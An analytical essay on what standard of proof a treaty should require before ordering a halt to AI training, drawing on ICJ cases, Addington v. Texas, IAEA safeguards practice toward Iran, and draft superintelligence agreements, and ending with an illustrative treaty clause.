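Even short pauses become expensive if there are many. If inspectors tested a safe system every month and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 72%. A cost estimate that counted only one pause would then be too low, because the developer would have to plan for several.

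## Which standard a finding that halts AI training should meet

The error-cost formula gives a standard of proof for a trigger finding only if people can roughly agree on how bad each mistake would be. Governments negotiating over a halt may not agree on that. Their lawyers would probably argue from what courts already do, which can lead to opposite answers.

### The two arguments

The argument for a high standard:

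1. Halting a training run is a grave matter for the developer and for the state where it works.
2. Courts require stronger proof in graver matters, and the International Court of Justice requires fully conclusive evidence in the gravest.
3. A trigger finding should therefore need very strong proof.

The argument for a low standard:

1. A trigger finding declares that a system is dangerous and accuses nobody.
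2. Courts require strong proof mainly to protect people and states from false accusations.
3. If the danger is real and nobody stops it, the harm may be permanent.
4. A trigger finding should therefore need less proof than most findings do.

Few writers on AI seem to have addressed this question directly. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to arguing for a high standard. It points out that governments don't pause most new technologies, and argues that anyone who wants a moratorium on AI research should therefore bear the burden of making it clear that the benefits would significantly outweigh the drawbacks. *Affirmative safety* (2024) takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that a lack of clear evidence of danger should not be enough for regulators, who could demand evidence that developers understand their systems and can keep certain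 risks acceptably low.

Both positions are about the burden of proof and leave open how sure an inspector has to be. The forum post also concerns whether to have a moratorium at all. States that had signed a treaty with a conditional halt would already have decided that a halt is worth its drawbacks when the condition is met, so they would only have to decide whether the condition was met. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda about limits that AI developers must not cross, lists among its open questions what to do after someone crosses one.

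### Three meanings of gravity

The argument for a high standard uses "grave" in two senses. Its first premise is about how serious an order's consequences are, but the International Court of Justice's rule is about how serious an accusation is. One can be serious without the other. The Court's finding that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide was a serious accusation, although the Court did not order Serbia to pay compensation. When a harbour master closes a port because divers may have seen an unexploded bomb, the consequences are serious but he accuses nobody. The Court's rule therefore does not support a high standard for a finding that halts AI training. Anyone arguing for one needs a precedent in which a court required more proof because of what its order would do.

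"Gravity" can also mean the harm that follows if a decision-maker misses a real danger, and gravity in this sense is a reason to require less proof. This reason carries less weight in most genocide judgments, because the killing is usually over by the time the Court rules. Wrongly rejecting the charge is then an injustice to the survivors, but it cannot cause the massacre. The harbour master has to decide before any explosion, so mistakenly leaving the port open may allow the bomb to go off.

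The argument for a low standard also has a gap. If a finding accuses nobody, there is one less reason for a high standard, but that only lowers the standard to the ordinary balance of probabilities. To justify anything lower, supporters need the premise about permanent harm, which is stronger for some dangers than for others. If the capability is helping people commit credit-card fraud, for example, the harm is neither permanent nor enormous, and inspectors could reasonably wait until the danger is more likely than not.

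The premise is strongest for human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that governments routinely take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Anyone who accepts this hardly needs a finding about a particular system. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a general halt to large-scale training instead of a conditional one.

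### The danger, the breach and the state

Suppose a health officer finds sewage bacteria in the sea and closes the town's beach. An inspector may later find that a hotel emptied its tanks into the water, and a court may then hold the town council responsible because it knew about the hotel and did nothing. The officer can be right about the water even if the hotel is innocent, since a storm may have flooded the sewers. She would be foolish to keep the beach open until the court ruled. But the hotel could fairly object if the council fined it based on one water sample.

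Findings about AI can be separated in the same way, and gravity has a different meaning for each.

| Finding | Accusation | Consequences | Harm if the decision-maker misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system has a dangerous capability | None | Training stops | The danger continues, perhaps with permanent results |
| A developer hid a training run | It broke the rules | Penalties and closer inspection | Hiding pays, and other developers may copy it |
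| A state is answerable for the hidden run | It broke a treaty | Sanctions, compensation or disgrace | The state escapes blame, though a halt can still protect people |

The argument for a high standard is strongest for a finding against a state, and the argument for a low standard applies only to a finding about an AI system. If a treaty used one standard for all these findings, it would be either too hard to stop dangers or too easy to make accusations.

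Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has a mismatch of this sort. It allows an inspection of a suspected site on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. It allows "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that someone is violating the agreement to develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at everything), or is about to. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft makes them a last resort and requires them to be necessary and proportionate. Even so, it would let a state accuse another and bomb its data centres on evidence that sounds hardly stronger than the evidence needed for an inspection.

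### What the Court's cases about danger support

*Corfu Channel* and *Bosnia v Serbia* are the obvious cases to cite for a finding that would halt AI training, because both involved a state's duty to act on a danger. The danger in the first was a minefield in 1946, and in the second it was a serious risk of genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. The Court still required Britain and Bosnia to prove the breach to a strict standard, so it does not relax its standard whenever a case is about a danger.

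Having something easier to prove helped Britain and Bosnia. Britain needed to prove only that Albania knew about the mines, not that it had plotted to lay them. Bosnia needed to prove only that Belgrade knew or should have known of a risk of genocide, not that it knew genocide was coming.

These cases therefore do not support a low standard for findings about danger. They do not support a high one either, because in both the Court decided, after a disaster, whether a state had done wrong. It did not decide how strong the signs of danger must be before anyone acts. If anything, the Bosnian judgment suggests the signs can be fairly weak, since Serbia had to act as soon as it should have known of a serious risk.

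The Court's closest equivalent to a finding that would halt AI training is an order for provisional measures, which requires only a prima facie case. But an order not to commit genocide places almost no burden on a law-abiding state, which already had to refrain from genocide, whereas a halt would stop a law-abiding developer from doing something that had been legal until that day.

### Proving a risk firmly or an event loosely

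A treaty can make a halt easier to order by accepting weaker proof, or by keeping strict proof and requiring inspectors to prove less. Suppose its drafters want training to stop when the chance of a catastrophe is at least 5%. They could let inspectors halt training if they think a catastrophe is at least 5% likely. Or they could require inspectors to be 95% sure that there is a serious risk, and define a serious risk as at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe.

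These rules sound alike but can give different results. Suppose a test suggests that a system could help someone build a biological weapon. The inspector thinks the test is 40% likely to be sound. If it is sound, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and if it is flawed, at zero. Her overall estimate of the risk is 8%, so the loose rule lets her halt training. The firm rule does not, because she is only 40% sure that the risk is serious.

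The firm rule works well for dangers that people understand. If engineers know that one in ten bridges with a certain crack collapses, they can be sure of the risk without knowing whether a particular cracked bridge will fall. The rule works less well for AI, where much of the doubt is about the tests. The loose rule accounts for that doubt, but it gives a developer few grounds for challenging a finding, because nobody can easily show that an inspector's estimate of 8% should have been 4%.

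Drafters can avoid much of this trouble by choosing an observable sign of danger and requiring firm proof of that sign. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes such a promise from Magic, an AI company, to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready. Anyone with access to the company's records could check with near-certainty whether this had happened, without having to prove that a model was dangerous. The paper criticises Magic for being vaguer about what happens after a test finds a danger, and calls for an explicit threshold for pausing and a clearer account of what would count as containing the danger.

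The amount of computing used in training is another observable sign. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Inspectors would have to establish how much computing a run used, which is much easier than establishing what the system can do. According to the draft's commentary, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so the limit is set low. Two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used about four and five times the limit. Inspectors applying a limit like this would seldom make a mistaken finding, yet it could stop many harmless runs. Those errors would come from the drafters' choice of limit, so they would not appear in the inspectors' record.

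The proposals also differ widely on where to set the limit. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one that would prohibit training only above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 25 times Scher and colleagues' limit. Another would prohibit development beyond an "unacceptable risk", which again raises the problem of proving a risk. The campaign group PauseAI would base its limit partly on whether a model is expected to be more capable than GPT-4, a 2023 model, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that such a limit may be hard to enforce.

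A treaty could instead require a safety margin. *AI Breakout Time* (2026) takes as its model the nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Under a similar rule for AI, inspectors would have to prove that a developer was too close to a forbidden capability, not that it had reached one. They would still need a reliable way to estimate how long the developer would take to reach it.

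In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the office of the American congressman Ted Lieu describes a bill under which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". A system may be able to cause such harm even if nobody is likely to use it that way. Under the same standard of proof, the government would therefore have much less to prove than if the bill's wording were "will cause".

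Drafters can also remove the need to prove intent. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the work of developers who exceed the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This would make inspectors' work far easier, since intent has been the hardest thing to prove in genocide cases. But it would also attribute that aim to a developer who had merely miscounted how much computing it used. The presumption does little harm if the only result is a halt, but it is a poor basis for condemning anyone.

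### Addington v. Texas: strong proof without an accusation

The precedent hardest to reconcile with a low standard is *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered when a state may confine a mentally ill person because he is dangerous. Texas had temporarily committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals seven times between 1969 and 1975. In December 1975 police arrested him for threatening to assault his mother, and she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. At trial he accepted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he probably was, and the jury agreed.

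The Texas courts disagreed about the standard. An appeal court required proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, but the state's supreme court thought the balance of probabilities was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court set a minimum between the two, "clear and convincing" evidence.

A finding of danger can need more proof than the balance of probabilities even when it accuses nobody of wrongdoing. Texas was not trying to punish Addington, and it had to show that he was ill and dangerous, not that he had committed a crime. The judges still required more than the balance of probabilities because he could lose his liberty indefinitely. They added that commitment can damage a person's standing, whether or not the damage is called "stigma". They also worried that a jury might commit someone for a few odd incidents, since everyone behaves strangely at times.

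*Addington* therefore supports the argument for a high standard, because it shows that the consequences of an order can justify requiring stronger proof even when nobody is accused. An inspector could treat a few strange outputs from an AI system as signs of a dangerous capability, which is much the same mistake the judges feared a jury would make.

But the judges' reasoning in *Addington* does not always favour more proof. They wrote that a person should not share the risk of error equally with society when the possible injury to him is "significantly greater than any possible harm to the state". Like the error-cost formula, this compares the harm from two mistakes, and the judges gave more weight to one man's freedom than to the harm he might do if Texas wrongly released him. For an AI system that could help kill thousands of people, the comparison may favour a halt, because a developer's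 interest in continuing a training run is not like a person's interest in staying out of a locked ward. For a system whose worst likely effect is modest, *Addington* is a better guide, and clear and convincing evidence might be a sensible requirement for a long halt.

The Court also had reasons not to require the criminal standard. Doctors, relatives and friends would keep observing the patient, so they would have many chances to correct a mistake. Releasing a seriously ill person without treatment would also be bad for him. And psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove danger beyond reasonable doubt. The article *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required the criminal standard anyway and left experts and lawmakers to deal with the unreliability of psychiatric opinion.

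This disagreement matters for AI because tests of AI systems are also unreliable. One response to an unreliable test is to accept weaker evidence, so that real dangers don't get through. The critics would instead trust the test less, to protect innocent people and harmless systems. They have the stronger argument about locking people up, because a doctor's uncertainty is a strange reason to confine someone on weaker evidence. Their answer is less attractive when the danger is enormous and a developer could benefit from keeping the tests bad.

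Four years later, in *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the lower standard, the balance of probabilities, for indefinitely committing people acquitted of a crime because they were insane. The prosecution had already proved beyond reasonable doubt that they had committed a criminal act, which was itself evidence of danger, and they each got a hearing within 50 days. An AI treaty could borrow both ideas. If inspectors had already proved that a developer hid a training run, they might need less evidence that the hidden system was dangerous. A developer that gets a prompt hearing also has less reason to complain about a low standard at the start.

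### Abuse, false alarms and the cost of a halt

A government might also exploit a low standard by exaggerating a danger to stop a rival country's AI industry while its own companies caught up. It could gain a great deal from this even if the rival's system were harmless, whereas the judges in *Addington* noted that Texas had nothing to gain from confining healthy people.

A strict standard would make such abuse harder only if someone independent applied it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key, without having to prove anything. A standard of proof in such a treaty would protect a developer only after the halt, and only if a tribunal could order the state to release its key.

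The choice of decision-maker therefore probably does more to prevent abuse than the standard. Scher and colleagues' draft requires the consensus of an Executive Council, at first the United States and China, before inspectors may visit a suspected site. Either country could block an inspection of itself, whether the inspection was justified or meant only to harass. The *Tentative Draft* would instead let a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. Both texts limit such inspections to 20 a year in any one country and let a state complain about misuse of Protective Actions.

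False alarms are a more serious objection, because they would occur even if everyone acted honestly. In the invented example with 20 dangerous systems in 1,000 training runs, halting after one positive test stops 16 dangerous systems and 98 safe ones. Developers might then start ignoring the orders, and if they ignored half, only about 8 dangerous systems would be halted. Requiring a second positive test would halt about 13 if developers still obeyed. A lower standard can therefore let more dangerous systems through than a higher one. Half is a guess, but anyone who proposes a low standard should ask how many needless halts developers would tolerate.

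The usual reply is to halt briefly and run the second test during the halt. An inspector who orders a week's pause for testing claims less than one who declares a system dangerous, so she should lose less trust if she turns out to be wrong. Similarly, a patient called back for another scan will probably forgive the hospital if the scan is clear, because it never told her that she had cancer.

Testing during the pause also avoids the risk of starting it too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which safety research continues while the developer still has a lead. In the model, the pause works only if it begins before the risk passes an agreed ceiling, lasts long enough to make resumed training acceptably safe, and ends within the lead. If the risk passes the ceiling while inspectors wait for strong proof, no later pause can meet these conditions, because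 a pause cannot undo risks the developer has already taken. But a pause can also be too short to achieve anything.

Even a short restriction can be costly and embarrassing. On 12 June 2026 the American government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not publish the order. Anthropic disabled access to both models in response, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), an analysis on the website Just Security. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, the German broadcaster DW reported.

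The June order concerned access to finished models, not training, and its ending left outsiders unable to tell whether it had been a mistake. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, who referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. This could mean that the danger had passed or that it had never been serious, and any suspicion the order created about the models may linger. In a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

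Review with a deadline can reduce these harms. The *Tentative Draft* lets its agency pause a training run when monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which is a very low threshold. The pause lasts until the agency considers the run safe, but urgent changes to the draft's training limits lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. The pauses would be better with a similar time limit, because an agency that never has to renew an order can leave it in place without looking at the evidence again.

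A review must also be able to detect mistakes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that assessors ask whether they could detect an error and reverse its consequences. A needless halt is harder to detect than a missed danger, because a dangerous system that keeps running may eventually cause visible harm, while a safe system that inspectors have switched off produces no evidence of their mistake. In *Addington*, the judges could count on doctors to keep observing the patient. To catch their own mistakes, inspectors would likewise have to keep testing a halted system and let the developer's experts test it too.

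All of this supports acting on weak evidence at first, when another test may soon correct a mistake. That reason no longer applies once inspectors have run every useful test. If they still think the danger is only 15% likely and want the halt to continue, they have to argue that failing to stop a dangerous system would be about six times as bad as stopping a safe one.

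## Writing the standard into a treaty

The drafters of a treaty can state how sure a decision-maker has to be, or leave that to whoever applies the treaty. The Genocide Convention contains nothing about proof, so the International Court of Justice had to devise its "fully conclusive" standard almost 60 years after states adopted the Convention. Other treaties and laws deal with proof in ways that the drafters of a conditional halt to AI training could borrow.

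### Treaties and laws that address proof

The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, sets the standard of proof in Article 66. The article, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Presumption of innocence*, gives the prosecutor the burden of proof and lets judges convict only if they are "convinced of the guilt of the accused beyond reasonable doubt". The drafters could agree on this because nearly all legal systems already used a similar standard for criminal trials, whereas no shared standard exists for declaring an AI system dangerous.

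The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on a vote rather than a standard of proof. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a particular site. Article IX sets no minimum for how strong the suspicion must be, but it gives the 41-member Executive Council 12 hours to stop the inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members (31 states) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Even so, no state asked for one in the Convention's first 25 years, so making inspections easy to request does not guarantee that states will request them.

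Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a quantity inspectors can measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a short version of its draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, estimates that about 30 models had passed that level by 2025. Under Article 52, the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception, but its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated".

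The AI Act thus requires the developer to persuade the regulator, but does not specify how strong the evidence must be. The presumption is tolerable because a developer that fails to rebut it only has to do more testing and reporting. If the same presumption halted training, developers would have much more reason to ask what "sufficiently" means.

### "Not able to verify"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Its agreements with those states follow a model from 1972, known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 19 of the model, the agency's Board of Governors may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to find that the state diverted anything.

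As Carlson explains in *IAEA safeguards* (2022), the negotiators chose this wording because they thought it unrealistic to expect proof of diversion, since inspectors are more likely to find signs of weapons work than an actual weapon. To give states some protection, they also required the Board, before acting, to consider how much assurance the agency's inspections have provided and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. If a state ignores this opportunity, the Board has another reason to act.

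Paragraph 19 resembles the rule-out standard that some AI developers have applied to their own models, because doubt is enough for action, but it does not specify how much doubt. No inspector can be completely certain that a whole country is hiding nothing, so a Board that read the paragraph literally could report almost any state. Carlson interprets it more moderately. He thinks that a state's failure to declare material shifts the burden to the state, which must then show that the failure had nothing to do with diversion. In his view, the Board must consider diversion more likely than not before finding that it occurred.

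### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The Board applied paragraph 19 to Iran on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had found traces of man-made uranium particles at sites Iran had not declared, and the agency had concluded that the sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at one site until 2018 and then moved it to an unknown location. The agency could not tell whether the undeclared uranium had been used up, had been mixed with declared material or was still hidden. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes the evidence of undeclared work as compelling but says it mostly added detail to what people already knew.

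In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's repeated failure to cooperate was "non-compliance" with its obligations. It found separately that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The first is a breach finding about conduct the agency had watched for years. The second, made under paragraph 19, is closer to a trigger finding because it describes a danger that nobody could rule out.

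Neither finding meant that Iran was building a bomb. Six days later Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the agency "could not affirm" that Iran was making a systematic effort to do so. Ukrainian News' headline, *IAEA does not believe Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons*, made a much stronger claim. Others could as easily have read the Board's finding as proof of a weapons programme. When an inspector can't rule something out, people tend to conclude that it is either true or false.

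The Board also could not control the consequences. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges, DW reported. According to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the vote, and the United States soon joined. The timing does not show that the resolution caused the attack, and the resolution did not authorise one. But a treaty that lets inspectors act on doubt should also specify how other states may respond to it.

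After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. By June 2026 the IAEA had been unable for a year to check a large amount of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and the Board repeated its paragraph 19 finding in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador replied that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

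This reply shows a weakness in the wording. "Not able to verify" applies whether a state is hiding uranium or can't safely open a bombed building. For such cases, Carlson points to another paragraph of the model agreement, which requires the state and the agency to promptly find a different way to check. Nobody had used it by 2022. Iran also refused to send updated reports on its nuclear material, which is harder to excuse because it could at least have reported what it knew.

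The Board's report does not halt any nuclear activity by itself. After an earlier report in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities. The Arms Control Association thinks similar action is unlikely this time, because Russia and China opposed the report and can veto any Council resolution. Although the standard for reporting Iran was low, the veto may keep the report from leading to an order to halt.

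### The draft agreements on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft would make it easier to prevent a training run than to stop one. Before any run above 10²² operations can begin, an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must approve it in writing, and either can refuse. The draft makes insufficient access to the training data a ground for refusal, but it sets no standard for refusing. A developer therefore has to satisfy the more sceptical inspector, at whatever level of certainty that inspector wants.

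Once a permitted run has started, the draft's technical body, like the agency in the *Tentative Draft*, can pause it over "worrisome" signs. Again, no standard of proof is set. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently veto a pause in its own territory. The low threshold would then have its full effect only on runs in other countries.

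In the process MIRI describes for suspected violations, a state has five days to answer an inquiry. The Executive Council may then confirm a violation and call for sanctions or the surrender of AI hardware. The summary doesn't mention a standard of proof for confirming a violation. Because the Council acts by consensus, it presumably could not confirm a violation by the United States or China without that country's agreement.

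Under Article IV of the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, by contrast, if the agency decides that a training run violates the treaty, it must give every party enough information to judge for itself. This makes it harder for one powerful state to hide a violation, but each party could apply a different standard of proof to the same evidence.

### Voting rules as hidden standards

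Suppose a treaty allows a halt to training when a system is more likely than not to be dangerous, and nine experts put the chance of danger at 30, 40, 45, 52, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 80%. Six of them think the standard is met. Training stops if the treaty requires five votes but continues if it requires seven, because the next most worried expert puts the chance at only 45%.

The IAEA's votes on Iran show how much the voting rule can matter. The resolution of June 2025 passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. The resolution of June 2026 received 21 votes in favor, and the decision that September to report Iran received 23. If the agency had required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, all three would have failed on the same evidence.

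MIRI names the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for challenge inspections in its draft treaty, but its inspections would be easier to block. Stopping an inspection under the Convention takes 31 states, while the United States or China could stop one alone under the draft. A suspicion that would easily lead to an inspection under the Convention might therefore never lead to one under MIRI's treaty.

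A standard of proof also matters less when governments do the voting. Russia and China voted against the Iran resolutions of June 2025 and September 2026, and a diplomat voting on instructions may not be estimating a probability. Experts who have to publish their reasons are more likely to apply the standard, or at least it is easier for others to tell when they haven't.

### An illustrative clause

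The clause below is an illustration with placeholder figures. It distinguishes the evidence needed to pause training from the evidence needed to keep it stopped or to accuse anyone.

1. The fact to be proved is that an AI system can perform a task listed in the Annex. Inspectors need not prove anyone's intent or fault.
2. The chief inspector may halt the system's training for up to 30 days if she finds at least a 10% chance that it can perform a listed task. She may not repeat the halt without new evidence.
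3. A panel of nine independent experts may continue the halt, by five votes, if it finds this more likely than not.
4. The panel may find that a state or developer broke this treaty only by seven votes and on clear and convincing evidence.
5. The inspectorate has the burden of proof.
6. If the developer or its state refuses a test or record that inspectors reasonably need, the temporary halt lasts until they provide it. Refusal alone does not prove that the system can perform a listed task. If access is impossible, both sides must agree on another way to check.
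7. A continued halt ends after six months unless the panel renews it under paragraph 3. The developer may request a review whenever it has new evidence. The panel must publish its reasons.

A 10% standard treats a missed danger as nine times as bad as a needless halt, while "more likely than not" treats them as equally bad. The danger does not become less serious after 30 days, so raising the standard at that point needs a reason. One reason is that inspectors can use the 30 days to test the system again, which should separate most of the dangerous systems from the safe ones. Another is that developers may stop obeying if long halts often turn out to be needless. Drafters who still consider a missed danger three times as bad as a needless halt should lower the figure in paragraph 3 to 25%.

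Suppose inspectors have the hypothetical test described earlier, in which a system that tests positive once has a 14% chance of being dangerous. That chance is high enough for a temporary halt. The outcome then depends on what happens during the 30 days.

| Next event | Chance that the system is dangerous | Result under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| An independent second test is positive | 57% | The panel may continue the halt |
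| An independent second test is negative | 3.5% | Training resumes |
| A second test is positive but shares the first one's flaw | 21% | Training resumes unless a better test is ready in time |
| The developer refuses the second test | At least 14% | Training stays halted until it allows the test |

Without paragraph 6, a developer that expected to fail the second test would be better off refusing it. The chance of danger might then stay near 14%, too low for the panel to continue the halt, and training would resume after 30 days. Paragraph 6 removes this advantage without requiring the panel to guess why the developer refused. The need for such guesses is the difficulty with the adverse inferences that the International Court of Justice drew against Myanmar.

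The case of the flawed second test is uncomfortable because training resumes despite about a one-in-five chance that the system is dangerous. Anyone who finds that risk unacceptable has a reason to lower the figure in paragraph 3 or to spend more on independent tests before the treaty takes effect.

Suppose inspectors also find that three weeks of records are missing from the developer's data centre, although the centre used a lot of electricity during those weeks. They think it 60% likely that the developer hid a training run and 40% likely that it did legitimate work and lost the records. That falls short of clear and convincing evidence, so the panel cannot find a breach. If the second test was positive and independent, the panel can still keep the system halted. Under a single standard of 50%, the panel could have found a breach as well. Under a single standard of 90%, it would have had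 to let training resume.

### The case against an explicit standard

A figure such as 10% looks more exact than it is. Two careful inspectors could put the danger at 6% and 15% from the same test result, and neither could prove the other wrong. An inspector might also choose an estimate to justify what she already wants to do. These problems are a good reason to distrust small differences between estimates, but a weaker reason to omit the standard, because an inspector who wants to halt a run on a 1% suspicion should have to explain why she thinks the danger is ten times as likely as the evidence suggests.

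An explicit standard may also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Governments with leading AI companies could calculate how often they would lose and ask for stricter proof, while other governments could ask for less. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153 avoided that argument by using a phrase that everyone could accept. Some proposals for AI would postpone the argument by halting development for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming. That might get a treaty signed sooner, but the organisation would then face the same dispute while a halt was already in force and one side was content for it to continue.

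A written standard leaves less room for judgment, too. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare nuclear material or activities to the IAEA in the 2000s. The Board considered the failures very serious but found neither state non-compliant. Carlson notes that poor training, weak regulators and misunderstandings contributed to both. A rigid rule might have forced the Board to report two states that probably weren't trying to build a bomb.

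But unexplained leniency looks like favouritism. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, asked whether the Board had found South Korea and Egypt non-compliant and, if so, why it had not reported them. He had run the agency's safeguards department, so if he was unsure, governments could hardly be expected to know. Carlson accepts that undefined terms give the Board useful flexibility, but thinks unclear and inconsistent decisions could damage the agency's credibility. In 2026 Russia, China and Iran complained that reporting Iran "risks politicizing" a technical matter. An AI inspectorate that halted one country's system but not another's would face the same complaint, and would have trouble answering it without a written standard.

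These objections apply mainly to putting percentages in the treaty. Drafters who can't agree on 10% could let the chief inspector act on "reasonable grounds to suspect" a listed capability, with worked examples in the Annex to explain the phrase. They would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof, what happens when a developer refuses a test, how many votes a finding needs and when a halt ends, because any of these can change the result as much as the percentage does.
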